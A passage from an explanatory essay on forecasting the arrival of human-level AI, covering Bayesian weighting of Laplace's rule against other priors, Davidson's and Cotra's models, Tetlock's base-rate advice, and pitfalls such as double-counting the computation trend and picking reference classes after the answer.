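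The weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a model with a first-year chance of 1 in 300. The chance of 70 straight failures was 1 in 71 under Laplace's rule and 81 per cent under the other model. By Bayes's rule, the weight on Laplace's rule should therefore have dropped from a half to about 2 per cent, and the combined chance for the ten years from 2026 should be 2.8 per cent. Keeping the weights equal would give about 7.5 per cent, the average of 12 per cent from Laplace's rule and 2.6 per cent from the other model.

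Combining scientific judgement with the record can have the odd result that a more pessimistic starting assumption leads to a more optimistic forecast. Davidson considered someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. By 2020 that person should have been more than 90 per cent sure that AGI was impossible, because Laplace's rule, their only alternative, had made early success likely. Had they started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, they would have been only 29 per cent sure, and would have given AGI by 2036 a 6.3 per cent chance instead of less than 2 per cent.

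Forecasters' scores can help set the weights as well, though the tournaments so far offer little guidance on long-range questions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, agrees with Kahneman that forecasters should start with the base rate and then adjust. To judge whether a particular American family has a pet, for example, they should first look up the share of households that have one, about 62 per cent in his example, and only then consider what the family is like. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of, and a base rate is usually a better starting point than a guess.

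The base rate for pet ownership is drawn from millions of households, so a few details about one family should not move an estimate far from it. Good evidence about AI systems should move the starting probability for human-level AI much further, because that probability is based on one unfinished project and some loose comparisons. A forecaster who makes only small adjustments out of respect for this base rate trusts it more than the evidence behind it justifies.

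### Counting one trend twice

Combining the science with the record works only if they are separate evidence. The growth of computation is the factor most likely to appear in both. A forecaster can extend it as a past trend and then cite it again, in a scientific model, as the cause of progress.

Suppose the growth of computation is what makes the evidence in the worked example ten times as probable if human-level AI is near. Counting it once raises the probability that human-level AI is near from 2.6 per cent to 21 per cent. A forecaster who counts it again under another name multiplies the odds by ten a second time and gets 73 per cent, and can't detect the mistake from the arithmetic alone.

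This error is easy to make with Davidson's results. He meant them to leave out the details of AI research, but a quarter of the initial weight in his central estimate went to versions that use Cotra's biological anchors to judge how much computation AGI might need. Someone who starts from his 8 per cent and then raises it because Cotra's model predicts AGI by mid-century is using part of her model twice. Starting from his calendar-year version, which ignores computation, and including computation only once, in the likelihood ratio, would be safer.

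Overlap can be harder to see when the sources are people. Surveyed researchers have read the same papers as the forecasters who build the models, and superforecasters have often read the surveys. If all of them expect AGI soon because of one chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart itself.

### Choosing the reference class last

The other mistake, which Yudkowsky warned Hanson about, is to decide on an answer and then look for past cases that support it. Bayes's rule does not prevent this. A sceptic can get almost any low estimate by choosing a large enough *b*, and an enthusiast can raise the estimate by starting the count in 2000.

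Using several classes, as Davidson did, makes this harder but not impossible, because someone still has to choose the classes and their weights. He did check whether his method would give implausible results for other technologies. Scientists are trying to build many world-changing technologies, and if giving each the same first-year chance implied that several would arrive every decade, that chance would be too high. This was one of his reasons for staying below 1 in 100.

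A stricter test would use cases where the answer is already known. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying his method to each, and checking whether the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. The people choosing the reference classes would need to work without knowing which technologies had succeeded. Otherwise, they could fit the starting assumptions to the results.
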